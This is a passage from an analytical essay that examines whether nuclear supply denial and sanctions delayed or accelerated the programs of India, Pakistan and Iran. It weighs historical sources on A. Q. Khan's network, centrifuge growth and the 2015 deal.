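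During the 1990 crisis with Pakistan over Kashmir, Indian scientists had not yet shown the air force the prototype weapon, according to Kampani's later book, *India's Nuclear Proliferation Policy*. India took 15 years to turn a device into a deliverable weapon, compared with 10 for Pakistan and 8 for South Africa, by Kampani's count, quoted in Strategic Study India (2014).

Sarkar doubted that secrecy could explain so much. *Article Review*, a review of Kampani's article in South Asian Voices, pointed out that India was poor, that it faced restrictions after 1974, and that other countries in the comparison had foreign help with their weapons. China helped Pakistan and Israel helped South Africa, while India has no known foreign helper. The review also objected that many of Kampani's interviews were anonymous, so other scholars can't easily check them. Kampani replied that India's government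 had been generous to its weapons scientists and had left few open records.

George Perkovich's *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999) gives more weight to domestic politics, in which scientists pressed for weapons and prime ministers hesitated on economic and moral grounds. Leaders also had military reasons to wait. India's conventional forces were stronger than Pakistan's, and a 1970 assessment in the prime minister's office warned that Pakistan would see an Indian bomb as aimed at itself, according to Joshi. Chakma's *Toward Pokhran II* (2005) describes India's policy from 1974 to 1998 as one of deliberate ambiguity, under which it expanded its capabilities as a hedge against China and Pakistan without declaring itself a nuclear power.

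These explanations fit different parts of the 24 years. India progressed slowly until 1989 mainly because no prime minister had ordered a usable weapon. Rajiv Gandhi did so only that spring, after reports that Pakistan already had several devices. After that, secrecy better explains the delay, because the government wanted the weapon but had not told the people who would have to deliver it.

American pressure mattered in both periods, mostly through the threat of punishment. Kampani stresses India's fear in the early and mid-1990s that Washington would block International Monetary Fund support while the Indian economy was fragile. Neither that fear nor the refusal to sell technology seems to have sped up the program. The fear may have delayed it by years, even if the refusal caused little delay.

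### How self-reliant did India become?

Indian engineers can make a good case that the cutoff strengthened them. Sethna, who ran the department in those years, later recalled that no foreigner would share know-how and said, "That was what helped us." After the Canadians left, Indian engineers finished the second Rajasthan reactor and then the Madras pair. They then developed a standard 220-megawatt design and enlarged it to 540 megawatts. By 2017, 18 of India's 22 power reactors were of the heavy-water type, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Performance Audit on Kudankulam Nuclear Power Project, Units I and II* (2017).

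India also got faster at finishing reactors. The last stage of the work, from pressure-testing the cooling system to commercial operation, took 854 days at the second Kakrapar reactor, which opened in 1995, and 161 days at the fourth Rajasthan reactor, which opened in December 2000. Export restrictions were still in force, so this is good evidence that a country can recover lost productivity by doing the work itself.

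But the department had decided by 1964, a decade before the test, that its third power station would be an Indian project. Its secretary told the 1989 inquiry that planners had lacked the foreign currency to import everything and had expected suppliers to refuse sooner or later. So the prospect of denial encouraged self-reliance well before the embargo. Sethna also objected to imports more broadly, writing that advanced technology from abroad gave only "illusions of progress".

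India also relied on a great deal of foreign help from its first reactor onwards. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) finds much truth in the claim that sanctions delayed India's power program and made it more expensive, but notes that this undermines the boast that the program was always self-reliant. India's main line of power reactors grew out of a Canadian design, and after the Canadians left, India kept what they had taught it. If Canada had refused to help in 1964, Indian engineers would have had much less to build on.

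The first Madras reactor cost 1.19 billion rupees instead of the planned 618 million, and the second cost 1.27 billion instead of 706 million. Inflation, delay and the switch to Indian suppliers caused most of the increase, but the accounts don't separate their effects. The accounts do show a weakness in Sethna's use of import percentages to measure self-reliance. Foreign purchases for the first reactor fell from 22 percent of the planned cost to 11 percent of the final cost, but the amount spent on them fell only from 139 million rupees to 125 million. The import share halved mainly because the rest of the project became much more expensive.

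### "Nuclear apartheid"

Indian politicians increasingly described the restrictions as an injustice. *India and non-proliferation export control regimes* (Sood 2018) reports that officials in the 1970s and 1980s regarded export controls as a new form of colonialism that kept poor countries from advanced civil technology. Some nuclear scientists became so committed to self-reliance that they rejected any suggestion of buying foreign technology. Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, defended the 1998 tests in an essay called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". The title compared the Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes of states to South Africa's system of racial rule.

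However, the government had refused to sign the treaty before the embargo began. On 13 April 1968 the Times of India ran the headline "India Will Not Sign Nuclear Pact Even If Aid Is Stopped". By then China had beaten India in a border war and tested a bomb, but no supplier had cut India off. Denial therefore can't have caused the refusal, though it may have made that position harder to abandon.

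Later governments kept to this position despite its disadvantages. Morarji Desai, who became prime minister in 1977, promised to conduct no more nuclear explosions but still refused full-scope safeguards. That year Indian officials heard that the NSG might invite India to join. They decided to decline any invitation because they thought the group wanted India as a customer under its rules and that membership would impose the treaty on India indirectly. In 1979 Canadian diplomats offered a fresh start while India was struggling to finish the second Rajasthan reactor. India turned them down because Canada wanted full-scope safeguards.

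This is strong evidence that India was determined to keep some nuclear sites free of inspectors, but much weaker evidence that denial made it want a bomb more. Desai's promise came three years after the cutoff, and the later moves towards weapons followed developments in Pakistan.

### What changed after the 2008 waiver?

In 2008 the NSG allowed its members to sell to India without full-scope safeguards, and India did not have to sign the treaty. If denial had been the main obstacle to nuclear power, capacity should then have grown quickly. Indian leaders expected it to. In 2007 Prime Minister Manmohan Singh hoped that renewed trade could raise the 2020 target from 20,000 to 40,000 megawatts, and Kakodkar aimed to import 40,000 megawatts of reactors in addition to those built at home, according to The India Forum (2019).

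India had 6,780 megawatts of nuclear capacity in 2017. Its largest reactors were two 1,000-megawatt Russian units at Kudankulam, supplied under a 1988 agreement with the Soviet Union. The waiver removed one obstacle for American companies hoping to sell reactors too, but a 2010 liability law made foreign suppliers wary, and the 2011 Fukushima accident revived Indian opposition to nuclear power.

India did obtain uranium from Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, France and Russia, and agreed to buy 3,220 tonnes from Canada over five years for $350 million, according to BOOM. Late reactors and a shortage of domestic fuel still contributed to missed generation targets in the decade to 2017, according to Electricity Forum's *Indian government takes steps to get nuclear back on track*. The waiver therefore suggests that by the 2000s denial hurt India mainly by leaving its existing reactors short of fuel. It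 can't show how many reactors India would have bought in the 1980s, before it had a liability law or its own established design.

By 2022 India had 23 power reactors operating and six under construction. Nuclear power supplied about 3 percent of its electricity, much as it had for decades. The breeder program was further behind. Breeder reactors make more fuel than they use, and India has planned since 1954 to run them on plutonium from its heavy-water reactors and later to use its large thorium deposits. A small test reactor based on a French design started up in 1985. In 2001 the department expected a 500-megawatt prototype to be running by March 2012, but in 2022 Sarkar described continuing delays and cost overruns of billions of dollars.

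Self-reliance is still a political goal. In February 2026, two members of parliament asked the prime minister whether home-built nuclear projects could strengthen a "self-reliant India" and how much capacity the country had added since 2014 (Department of Atomic Energy, *Domestic Nuclear Power Generation*, 2026).

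## Did denial push Pakistan onto a faster route?

Pakistan decided to build a bomb before its suppliers began to cut it off. In December 1971 it lost a war with India and the eastern part of the country, which became Bangladesh. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto took power that month. In January 1972 he gathered Pakistan's leading scientists in Multan and told them to make a nuclear weapon, reportedly within three years. He also replaced the head of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, who reportedly opposed the idea, with Munir Ahmad Khan, a supporter.

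India's test in May 1974 made the work more urgent. Feroz Khan (2012), in *Eating Grass*, dates the formal commitment to weapons to a cabinet defence committee meeting on 15 June 1974. Bhutto was in a hurry, so the committee decided that scientists should work on fissile material and weapon design at the same time. By September they had chosen a test site, although Pakistan had no fissile material. Bhutto also sought protection abroad, asking the nuclear powers to guarantee threatened states against nuclear blackmail. At the United Nations, Pakistan proposed a nuclear-free zone in South Asia, which most members supported, but the nuclear powers abstained.

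Feroz Khan is well informed but not neutral. He is a retired brigadier who worked for the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and he needed the government's permission to interview retired officials and scientists. Pakistan keeps its archives closed. Declassified American records provide a check on his account, though Perkovich (2006) warns in *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them?* that only a few people in Pakistan knew the detailed story and that many of them have died.

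Mansoor Ahmed, a Pakistani scholar, gives India's test a smaller role. According to Fair's (2023) review of his book *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb*, he argues that Pakistan's nuclear officials had pushed since the 1960s for technology that could serve either power stations or weapons. Whichever account is right, Pakistan had made its decision before the main refusals came.

### The plutonium plan

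Pakistan's obvious source of plutonium was the power reactor Canada had built at Karachi. In 1973, Bhutto opened talks with a French firm about a reprocessing plant at Chashma to separate the plutonium. Both sites were to be under safeguards, so using them for a bomb would have meant deceiving or expelling the inspectors. Ahmed doubts that Pakistan planned to do either, and says it wanted the French plant mainly to acquire the technology and build up civil nuclear power.

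In June 1974, a senior IAEA official told Munir Khan that Pakistan would be punished for India's explosion. Canada ended supplies to the Karachi reactor in 1976, although Pakistan had accepted IAEA safeguards in all its agreements with Canada.

Pakistan now had to make its own reactor fuel. Feroz Khan writes that by 1980 new plants were producing it, along with the uranium compound that centrifuges need. He quotes N. M. Butt, a former head of Pakistan's main nuclear research institute, who believed that the embargo taught engineers to make what they used to buy and left the country "more nuclear capable". An American memo of August 1981, however, reports that a shortage of one imported alloy had almost stopped production of fuel outside safeguards. Canada's refusal led Pakistan to make more for itself, but making fuel brought the country no closer to a plutonium bomb while it had no way to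 reprocess that fuel.

The French contract lasted longer. American diplomats pressed France to drop it, and France first proposed changing the plant so that its product would be useless for weapons. General Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in July 1977, refused. His refusal convinced the French government that Pakistan wanted a bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010). Cables in that collection show that France made its final decision in the first half of 1978 and that Pakistan announced the cancellation on 23 August.

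Pakistan then tried to finish the plant without French help and made enquiries in Rome, Tokyo and Madrid. It failed, and the building remained an "empty shell" for decades. The Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* quotes that phrase from the website Arms Control Wonk.

### The centrifuges were already under way

Pakistan took up enrichment after India's test, in addition to its plutonium plan. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was then working in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. According to Wood and colleagues, India's test prompted him to copy Urenco's centrifuge designs for Pakistan. Dutch officials suspected in 1975 that he was a spy but didn't stop him. By July 1976 he was running his own enrichment laboratory in Pakistan, while the French contract was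 still in force.

A. Q. Khan later claimed that the project had been stalled until he revived it. He had an interest in saying so, because his laboratory and the Atomic Energy Commission were bitter rivals for money and credit. Ahmed disputes this and describes a purchasing effort that began before A. Q. Khan returned to Pakistan. But Ahmed is Munir Khan's nephew, and Fair thinks he favours his uncle's side. Both camps agree that a centrifuge project existed before A. Q. Khan took it over, and therefore before France withdrew.

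The table sets the two routes side by side.

| Date | Enriched uranium | Plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | | Talks begin with a French firm on a reprocessing plant |
| 1974–75 | Centrifuge project begins | |
| 1976 | A. Q. Khan takes charge of a separate laboratory | Canada ends supplies to the Karachi reactor |
| 1978 | British officials uncover purchases for centrifuges | France cancels the reprocessing plant |
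| 1980 | Plant supplying uranium to the centrifuges is ready | Pakistan makes some of its own reactor fuel |
| 1983 | Enough for one weapon | |
| 1998 | Nuclear tests, 28 and 30 May | First production reactor starts up at Khushab |

The 1983 date rests partly on A. Q. Khan's word, but it fits an American forecast from January 1979 that Pakistan would be able to test a uranium device by 1983, and more probably by 1984. Feroz Khan adds that in March 1983 the Atomic Energy Commission carried out its first "cold" test, a trial of a device without a nuclear explosion.

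### Did losing the French plant cause the switch?

Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* suggests that Pakistan may have concentrated on enrichment because American pressure was closing off reprocessing. This reasonably explains Pakistan's priorities after 1978, when enrichment was the only route still progressing, but it can't explain why the enrichment project began, about three years before France withdrew from the reprocessing deal.

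Pakistani officials may have expected the refusal. They had the IAEA official's warning in 1974, and the main suppliers were meeting in London by 1975. If the Pakistanis took up enrichment as insurance against a cutoff, the prospect of denial caused the switch, even though denial itself did not. But they had other good reasons to pursue enrichment. A secret centrifuge plant would have no inspectors, unlike the Karachi reactor, and A. Q. Khan had brought home designs that very few countries possessed. The government had also told its scientists to hurry, so it might well have wanted two routes whatever France did.

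It is also unclear whether switching from plutonium to enrichment saved time. Pakistan had enough enriched uranium for a weapon about 15 years before it started its first reactor for making plutonium outside safeguards, but part of that gap arose because suppliers' denials had severely set back the plutonium route. Another part probably reflects how little Pakistan needed plutonium once it had enriched uranium.

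The fairer comparison is with a plutonium program that kept its French plant. In December 1975 American intelligence estimated that Pakistan, given such a plant, could have a device as early as 1978, five years before it actually had one. But that was the earliest date technically possible, and big nuclear projects often run late, as India's did. If the plutonium program had run five years late, both routes would have produced a bomb at the same time. Ahmed rejects the idea that Pakistan would have mastered plutonium sooner if France had stayed. On his account the cancellation made little difference to the date of the first bomb, whereas the American estimate implies that it caused a delay.

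The cancellation could still have helped if it freed money and engineers for enrichment. That may have happened to some extent, but rival organisations ran the two routes, and the Atomic Energy Commission kept trying to complete the reprocessing plant. Any time saved would also have had to exceed the delay that export controls caused to the centrifuge project.

### Two years' delay

Those controls were weak when Pakistan most needed them to be. The suppliers' lists still left out dual-use goods, so much of what A. Q. Khan's agents wanted was legal to sell. British officials found suspicious orders in 1978 and banned the export of one important item, but too late to stop a shipment. That November, a West German diplomat assured the Americans that his country's controls were more than adequate, although Pakistan had already made significant purchases there.

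The United States then joined Britain in asking other governments to stop particular sales. Williamson (1981), in *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan*, counted some 300 American approaches in three years. He was an official at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and wrote the memo that reported Pakistan's trouble with reactor fuel. Using American information, France stopped a firm from shipping 9,000 of the 10,000 centrifuge parts Pakistan had ordered. Switzerland seized about 500 more, the first batch of an order for some 6,500.

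Williamson estimated that all this had delayed enrichment by about two years and reprocessing probably by less. He explained that the Americans wanted to force Pakistan to make parts itself because this would take up more of its few skilled engineers' and managers' time than buying them. Butt counted this indigenization as a gain from the embargo, while Williamson saw it as the means of slowing the program down. Both may have been right, because the same work can teach engineers a skill while delaying the program.

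The two-year figure comes from the agency that had initiated nearly all the approaches, so it may overstate the delay. In January 1979, CIA analysts thought Pakistan had probably already obtained all the critical technology and that export controls could only "marginally complicate" its work. Pakistan then produced enough uranium for its first weapon at about the time American intelligence had forecast as the campaign began. If the campaign did delay Pakistan by two years, Pakistan would otherwise have reached that point well before the forecast date. The forecasters may have already allowed for tighter controls, or the real delay may have been shorter. Neither possibility suggests that the controls sped up enrichment.

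Domestic problems probably also slowed Pakistan's nuclear program. A review by the Arms Control Association cites sudden changes of government, purges of Bengali and Ahmadi scientists, and the feud between the two laboratories.

### How much came from China?

Foreign help contributed a good deal to Pakistan's bomb even after Western governments turned against the program. Political scientist Matthew Kroenig told a Carnegie Endowment audience that China gave Pakistan a bomb design, help with enrichment and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. If so, Pakistan may have had the material for a bomb before its own centrifuges could supply it, and the 1983 milestone marks what Pakistani engineers achieved rather than when the country could first have armed itself.

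In November 1978 the State Department did not believe that China would help Pakistan get a nuclear capability, but according to later press accounts, China had begun helping in 1976.

The dates give little support to the idea that denial drove Pakistan to China, in the way that the American embargo of 1950 pushed China towards the Soviet Union. Bhutto turned to China for nuclear cooperation soon after India's test, before Canada or France had withdrawn, and China had its own reasons to strengthen a neighbour of India. China's help does show how hard it was to deny Pakistan anything for long. It also weakens the claim that Pakistan built its bomb alone, as do the loans from Saudi Arabia and Libya that helped to pay for it. Speakers discussed those loans at the event described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Eating Grass* (2012).

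### Did cutting aid stiffen Pakistan's resolve?

The Carter administration quietly suspended development aid to Pakistan in September 1977 over the French plant. In October 1978, after France had withdrawn, it offered to resume the aid and had agreements worth $37 million ready for approval. By then American officials were learning about the centrifuges. On 6 April 1979 they announced a second cutoff, this time under the Symington amendment.

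American officials had little faith that denial would stop Pakistan's program. In January 1979 the American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, confronted Zia with evidence of the enrichment plant at Kahuta. Zia called it ridiculous and offered to let American experts visit any site they liked, but his foreign ministry withdrew the offer. When Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, came to Pakistan in March, neither Zia nor his foreign minister, Agha Shahi, denied the weapons effort, by Hummel's account, and both refused to halt it. An interagency group concluded that month that sanctions alone would not change Zia's mind. Hummel thought that only a security guarantee against India might change it, and that supplier controls would merely "buy time".

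The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 provides a useful test because it reversed American policy for reasons unrelated to Pakistan's program. If American pressure had been sustaining Pakistan's resolve, easing it should have weakened that resolve. Carter offered $400 million in aid in 1980, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". That April, the CIA reported that Pakistani officials thought Washington had resigned itself to their getting a bomb, and that India's talk of further "peaceful" explosions had strengthened their determination.

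President Reagan waived the cutoff from 1982 and greatly increased the aid, but Pakistan did not slow down. In July 1982 Reagan sent General Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to meet Zia secretly after American intelligence detected a rise in covert purchasing, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. The administration concluded that Zia had lied, but it needed him for the war in Afghanistan. In 1983, while receiving American aid, Pakistan reached the point of having enough uranium for its first weapon.

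Neither the 1979 cutoff nor the waiver that lifted it had a visible effect on the program's pace. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* is also critical of American efforts to dissuade Pakistan between 1972 and 1980. The waiver may have done more harm than the cutoff, because Zia could see from it that he could have both the aid and the bomb.

Pakistani accounts describe a backlash. Feroz Khan writes that each small success against the embargo bred a "culture of defiance" among the scientists, and Stanford University Press's summary of his book, *Eating Grass*, presents foreign opposition as having strengthened national resolve behind the program. A perceived double standard fed this defiance, and Shahi complained to Christopher that the United States had never pushed India as hard. But defiance helped scientists persist in a policy that their government had already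 chosen. At the Carnegie event, Feroz Khan listed sanctions among the obstacles to the program and named the defeat of 1971 as its trigger.

The Pressler cutoff of October 1990 came too late to keep Pakistan from a first bomb, and it followed the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan, when the United States needed Pakistan less. Pakistani officials said in the early 1990s that they had stopped producing weapon-grade uranium, although no inspectors could check. If that was true, American pressure may have slowed the growth of the arsenal for a few years. Pakistan kept working on the Khushab reactor in secret. Benazir Bhutto, Zulfikar's daughter and prime minister for a second time from 1993, let India know that Pakistan would finish and run it unless India capped its plutonium stockpile, a condition that did not involve American aid.

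India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. On 15 May, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif told a visiting American envoy that Pakistan was in no hurry to follow. Pakistan tested on 28 May, even though President Clinton had just penalised India for its tests. Eight years under the Pressler amendment had probably made that decision easier, because the United States had already withdrawn most of its military aid to Pakistan and had less left to withhold.

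### From buying to selling

Denial did change how Pakistan bought nuclear equipment. Williamson reported that the American campaign had led it to use ever more elaborate purchasing schemes, with cover organisations in Pakistan, Europe, Canada and the Middle East. These schemes made parts more expensive and slower to arrive. They also gave A. Q. Khan suppliers and middlemen who knew how to get centrifuge goods past export controls and who worked mainly for money.

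In the 1980s he began to sell. The main approaches, as speakers at the Carnegie Endowment and Wood and colleagues describe them, were these:

| Country | Offer or sale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 2,000 early centrifuges, offered in 1987 | Bought designs, parts and a few machines |
| Iraq | Centrifuge parts and designs | Declined, fearing a trap |
| South Africa | Centrifuge designs, offered in 1989 by an associate | Declined because of the price |
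| Libya | Plant with 6,000 centrifuges, and a weapon design, in the 1990s | Bought, then gave up the program under American and British pressure |
| North Korea | Centrifuges, parts and designs | Received them |

Western governments broke up the network in 2003. Pakistan confirmed the transfers the next year but has denied authorising them. A. Q. Khan said at one point that he had permission and at another that his network had acted without his active participation. Neither he nor the government offered proof. David Albright, a physicist who has studied the network, concludes that senior officials gave some form of approval for the transfers to North Korea, but not for those to Libya or most of those to Iran.

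Denial was only one cause of these sales. Pakistan would have had little need of a covert network without export controls, but the sales also required a man who wanted to profit, old centrifuges that Pakistan no longer needed, and a government that let him run his laboratory with little supervision. India evaded export controls too, and no comparable trade came out of its program. Still, the sales are the clearest example of denial helping proliferation. The controls may have delayed Pakistan by two years, but the network it built to evade them gave Iran its first centrifuge designs and parts in 1987.

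## Did Iran's enrichment grow because of sanctions or in spite of them?

Iran had centrifuge designs by 1987 but did not enrich uranium in a full cascade until 2006. Pakistan, working from the same family of designs, had enough uranium for a weapon less than ten years after starting its centrifuge project. Iran then went from 164 installed centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,500 in 2013, while the Security Council, the United States and the European Union imposed increasingly heavy sanctions.

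Iran's enrichment grew slowly before the UN's export bans and quickly after them, which suggests that the bans backfired but doesn't show that they caused the growth. A new enrichment plant normally adds machines for years after it opens, whatever foreign governments do.

| Date | Centrifuges installed | Highest enrichment | Enriched uranium (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2006 | 164 | 3.6% | Test amounts |
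| Mid-2010 | About 8,000 | 20% | About 1,550 |
| November 2013 | About 19,500 | 20% | About 5,000 |
| January 2016 | About 6,000 | 3.67% | About 200 allowed |
| May–June 2025 | Almost 22,000 | 60% | Over 9,200 |

The 2006 figures come from an IAEA report reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the 2010 figures from Volpe's *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015), and the 2013 figures from the IAEA's *Mise en œuvre de l’accord de garanties TNP et des dispositions pertinentes* (2013). For 2025, the number of centrifuges comes from the Institute for Science and International Security (2025) and the stockpile from the IAEA (2025). Figures published before 2016 gave the weight of the gas that centrifuges process, which is about two-thirds uranium. The stocks above count only the uranium, so they are lower than those published figures. The 2013 figure also leaves out uranium that Iran had converted from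 gas into other forms.

### Fourteen years without a working centrifuge plant

Iran first set back its nuclear program itself. The revolutionary government that took power in 1979 abandoned the Shah's contracts with French and German firms, including the one for a power station at Bushehr, and stripped the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran of its budget. By 1981 the country was at war with Iraq, and its leaders wanted to revive the program. European firms were wary of losing contracts again, and in 1984 the Reagan administration set out to freeze all nuclear trade with Iran. Iraqi aircraft bombed the unfinished station at Bushehr that year, and no government would approve the sale of a reactor to Iran.

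In 1985 Iran turned to secret enrichment, which Volpe considers a natural response to these constraints. Denial is more likely to have changed Iran's route than Pakistan's, because Iran had first tried and failed to buy reactors. The offer from A. Q. Khan's network also contributed, as did the war, because workshops are easier than reactors to hide from bombers. The new route was slow, and Iranian scientists did not feed uranium into a centrifuge until 1999, 14 years after the decision.

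President Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani tried again in the 1990s to buy nuclear technology openly. China signed a contract in 1990 to build three reactors, then backed out under American pressure, and in October 1997 it promised not to begin any new nuclear cooperation with Iran. But it left Iran with the documents for a uranium conversion plant. Russia agreed in January 1995 to finish one reactor at Bushehr for $800 million. It refused American requests to cancel, but promised to take back the used fuel, which would contain plutonium. Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, told the Senate in 1997 that refusals to supply Iran had "significantly slowed" its program. He was defending his own department's work, but the dates support his claim.

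American pressure also unintentionally gave Iran less reason to limit its centrifuge work. While Rafsanjani hoped to buy reactors, he kept that work small, because suppliers might have backed out if they discovered a larger secret program. This concern mattered less once his hopes had mostly failed. After the 1997 election the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had the atomic energy organisation reorganised around enrichment. When an Iranian scientist questioned the economics, its new head, Gholam Reza Aghazadeh, replied, "We are going to do this by ourselves." Aghazadeh received about $800 million and spent most of it on centrifuges.

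That is fairly good evidence that denial led Iran to try harder, but it isn't conclusive, because the United States had also banned all trade with Iran in 1995, and Iranian leaders believed it wanted to overthrow them. Aghazadeh was also a much better manager than his predecessor. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist whom Volpe cites, blames mismanagement for most of Iran's slow progress, while Volpe thinks deliberate caution explains some of it. In any case, the extra effort came after more than a decade in which Iran had achieved very little, so denial probably slowed the program more than it sped it up.

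### A plan for 50,000 machines

In August 2002 Iranian exiles revealed that their government was building an enrichment complex at Natanz. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, visited in February 2003. He found a pilot plant meant for 1,000 centrifuges and a commercial plant meant for more than 50,000, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Milestones*.

Iran made these plans at least three years before the Security Council acted, which seriously weakens the claim that UN sanctions caused the later growth. Even in 2013, Iran had installed less than 40 percent of the machines it had planned.

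After the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, Iranian officials feared that their country would be next. That October, Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, and the Europeans promised to keep Iran's case out of the Security Council for the time being. Iran's pilot enrichment plant, which had started up in June, shut down in December (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Khamenei also halted work on a nuclear weapon, according to an American intelligence estimate published in 2007.

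Iran kept building centrifuges during the suspension, which its chief negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, interpreted as covering only enrichment itself. By mid-January 2004, Iran had made and assembled about 120 more. Further agreements in 2004 closed some of the loopholes. By Volpe's count, the number of centrifuges at Natanz grew from about 150 to more than 1,000 during the talks, though Iran had not yet assembled them into working cascades.

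In early 2005 Rouhani proposed that Iran resume enrichment with inspectors permanently at Natanz and a written promise never to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Europeans refused because the United States insisted that Iran have no enrichment at all. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, who became president that August, ended the suspension. The threat of war and of referral to the Security Council had led Iran to pause enrichment but not to give it up.

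### Growth under sanctions, 2006 to 2013

Iran resumed enrichment in February 2006 and completed its first 164-centrifuge cascade in March. It was running a second cascade by October, two months before Resolution 1737 banned sales of enrichment goods. By November 2007 it had a unit of 18 cascades with nearly 3,000 centrifuges at the main Natanz plant, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*.

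From then until mid-2010 Iran added about 1,900 centrifuges a year. Over the next three years, while the United States and Europe extended their sanctions to banks and oil, Iran added almost 4,000 a year, roughly double the earlier rate.

But Iran's progress also caused some of those sanctions. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders exposed a second enrichment plant, which Iran was building in secret at Fordow. In February 2010 Iran began enriching to 20 percent. The secret plant and the higher enrichment both helped the United States win Russian and Chinese votes for Resolution 1929 that June.

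The number of installed machines also overstates Iran's capacity. In November 2013 Iran was feeding uranium into only 52 of the 90 first-generation cascades at its main plant, and into none of the 1,008 second-generation machines there. Only about half of the centrifuges installed across Natanz and Fordow were operating, or about 10,000 according to the Arms Control Association's *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program*.

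Iran's move to 20 percent enrichment began with a supply problem. A research reactor in Tehran needed new fuel, and in June 2009 the United States learned that Iran had asked the IAEA to help find a seller. American officials proposed a swap in which Iran would export 1,200 of its roughly 1,500 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and receive finished fuel. Iran's negotiators accepted in Geneva on 1 October but backed out less than three weeks later, apparently because Khamenei objected to giving up the uranium. Iran then announced that it would enrich the uranium itself, although it could not yet turn it into finished fuel. Denial did not force Iran to enrich to 20 percent, since the suppliers had offered to sell on conditions, but it gave Iran a civilian justification that it would have lacked if it could have bought fuel freely.

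### The 2015 deal and its collapse

Rouhani became president in August 2013. Over the next three months Iran installed four centrifuges at its main plant, compared with 1,861 in the previous three months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *UN Nuclear Watchdog* (2013). The halt was almost certainly a political decision, since suppliers had not suddenly tightened their controls.

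That November, Iran and six powers reached an interim deal. Iran stopped enriching above 5 percent, agreed to eliminate its stock of 20 percent gas and froze its centrifuge program, in return for about $6–7 billion in sanctions relief. It could continue low-level enrichment, and its stock of low-enriched gas grew from 7,154 to 8,290 kilograms in a year (IAEA 2014). The full agreement of July 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, went much further. Iran kept about 6,000 first-generation centrifuges, 5,060 of them enriching at Natanz, and put the rest into storage.

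Iran's enrichment program shrank as sanctions eased, but Iran made the cuts in exchange for the relief, so the decline doesn't show that sanctions had been driving the program. Nobody knows what Iran would have done if the sanctions had lapsed without a deal.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then began to breach them in 2019. It moved slowly at first, and in November 2020 it still had 5,060 first-generation centrifuges enriching at Natanz and had just started a single cascade of 174 second-generation ones, according to the IAEA (2020). By October 2022 it had installed 12 second-generation cascades and was planning three more, the Taipei Times (2022) reported. Iran first enriched uranium to 60 percent in 2021, and its stock of that material grew from 165 kilograms in August 2024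 to 409 in May 2025.

The expansion that followed Trump's decision is the best evidence that sanctions made the program grow. His decision, unlike the Security Council's in 2010, did not follow an Iranian advance, so the sanctions were not a response to the growth. But Trump also broke an agreement under which Iran had given up most of its centrifuges, and Iran might well have expanded in response to that even if the penalties had been milder. The renewed sanctions were also aimed mainly at Iran's economy, so the expansion is weak evidence about the effect of refusing to sell nuclear goods.

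The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington group that favours pressure, emphasises in *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress* that most of the expansion came under President Biden. It adds that the deal would have permitted massive growth later. The delay between the sanctions and the expansion suggests that sanctions alone did not set the pace. But Iran had lost the main benefit of the deal before it broke any limit, and permission for later growth can't explain growth in 2021.

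### Did sanctions bring Iran to the table?

Arguments about Iran are unusually partisan. *Seizing Nuclear Tehran* (2022) compares them to the Cold War study of the Kremlin and lists the usefulness of sanctions among the assumptions that bias research. Hoeller (2025) identifies five moments when outside pressure and Iranian domestic decisions came together, rather than a single cause. The 2013 election was probably such a moment.

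Einhorn, who helped negotiate with Iran under President Obama, thought sanctions were giving Iran a growing incentive to make a deal. Iran's oil sales fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1 million in 2013. Annual revenue dropped from about $100 billion to $35 billion, and the economy shrank.

Debate among Iran's 2013 presidential candidates is even better evidence, because they were competing for Iranian votes and had little reason to make American policy look good. In a televised debate that June, Ali Akbar Velayati, a conservative, attacked the country's nuclear negotiator for failing to get a deal while sanctions increased. Rouhani, who won the election eight days later, said it was good to have centrifuges spinning, provided that people's lives were "also spinning".

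Sceptics point to what the United States gave up. A Japan Times article (2016) attributes the deal to Rouhani's election and an American retreat from "no enrichment" to "no bomb". *The Apparent Success of Iran Sanctions* (Macaluso, 2015) argues that sanctions changed Iran's strategy but not its policy, and were counterproductive. The timing of the American concession lends support to this view. In 2005, when Iran had about 1,000 centrifuges and was running none of them, Rouhani offered to accept inspected enrichment. The United States accepted Iranian enrichment only after Iran had installed 19,500.

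The two offers differed, though. In 2005 Iran offered more inspections but no lasting limit on the size of its program. In 2015 it agreed to put more than two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage and give up nearly all its enriched uranium. Sanctions probably account for much of the difference, and the American concession explains why the talks could succeed at all. The oil and banking sanctions mattered most here; the export bans had been in force for almost seven years without producing a deal.

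### Building to bargain

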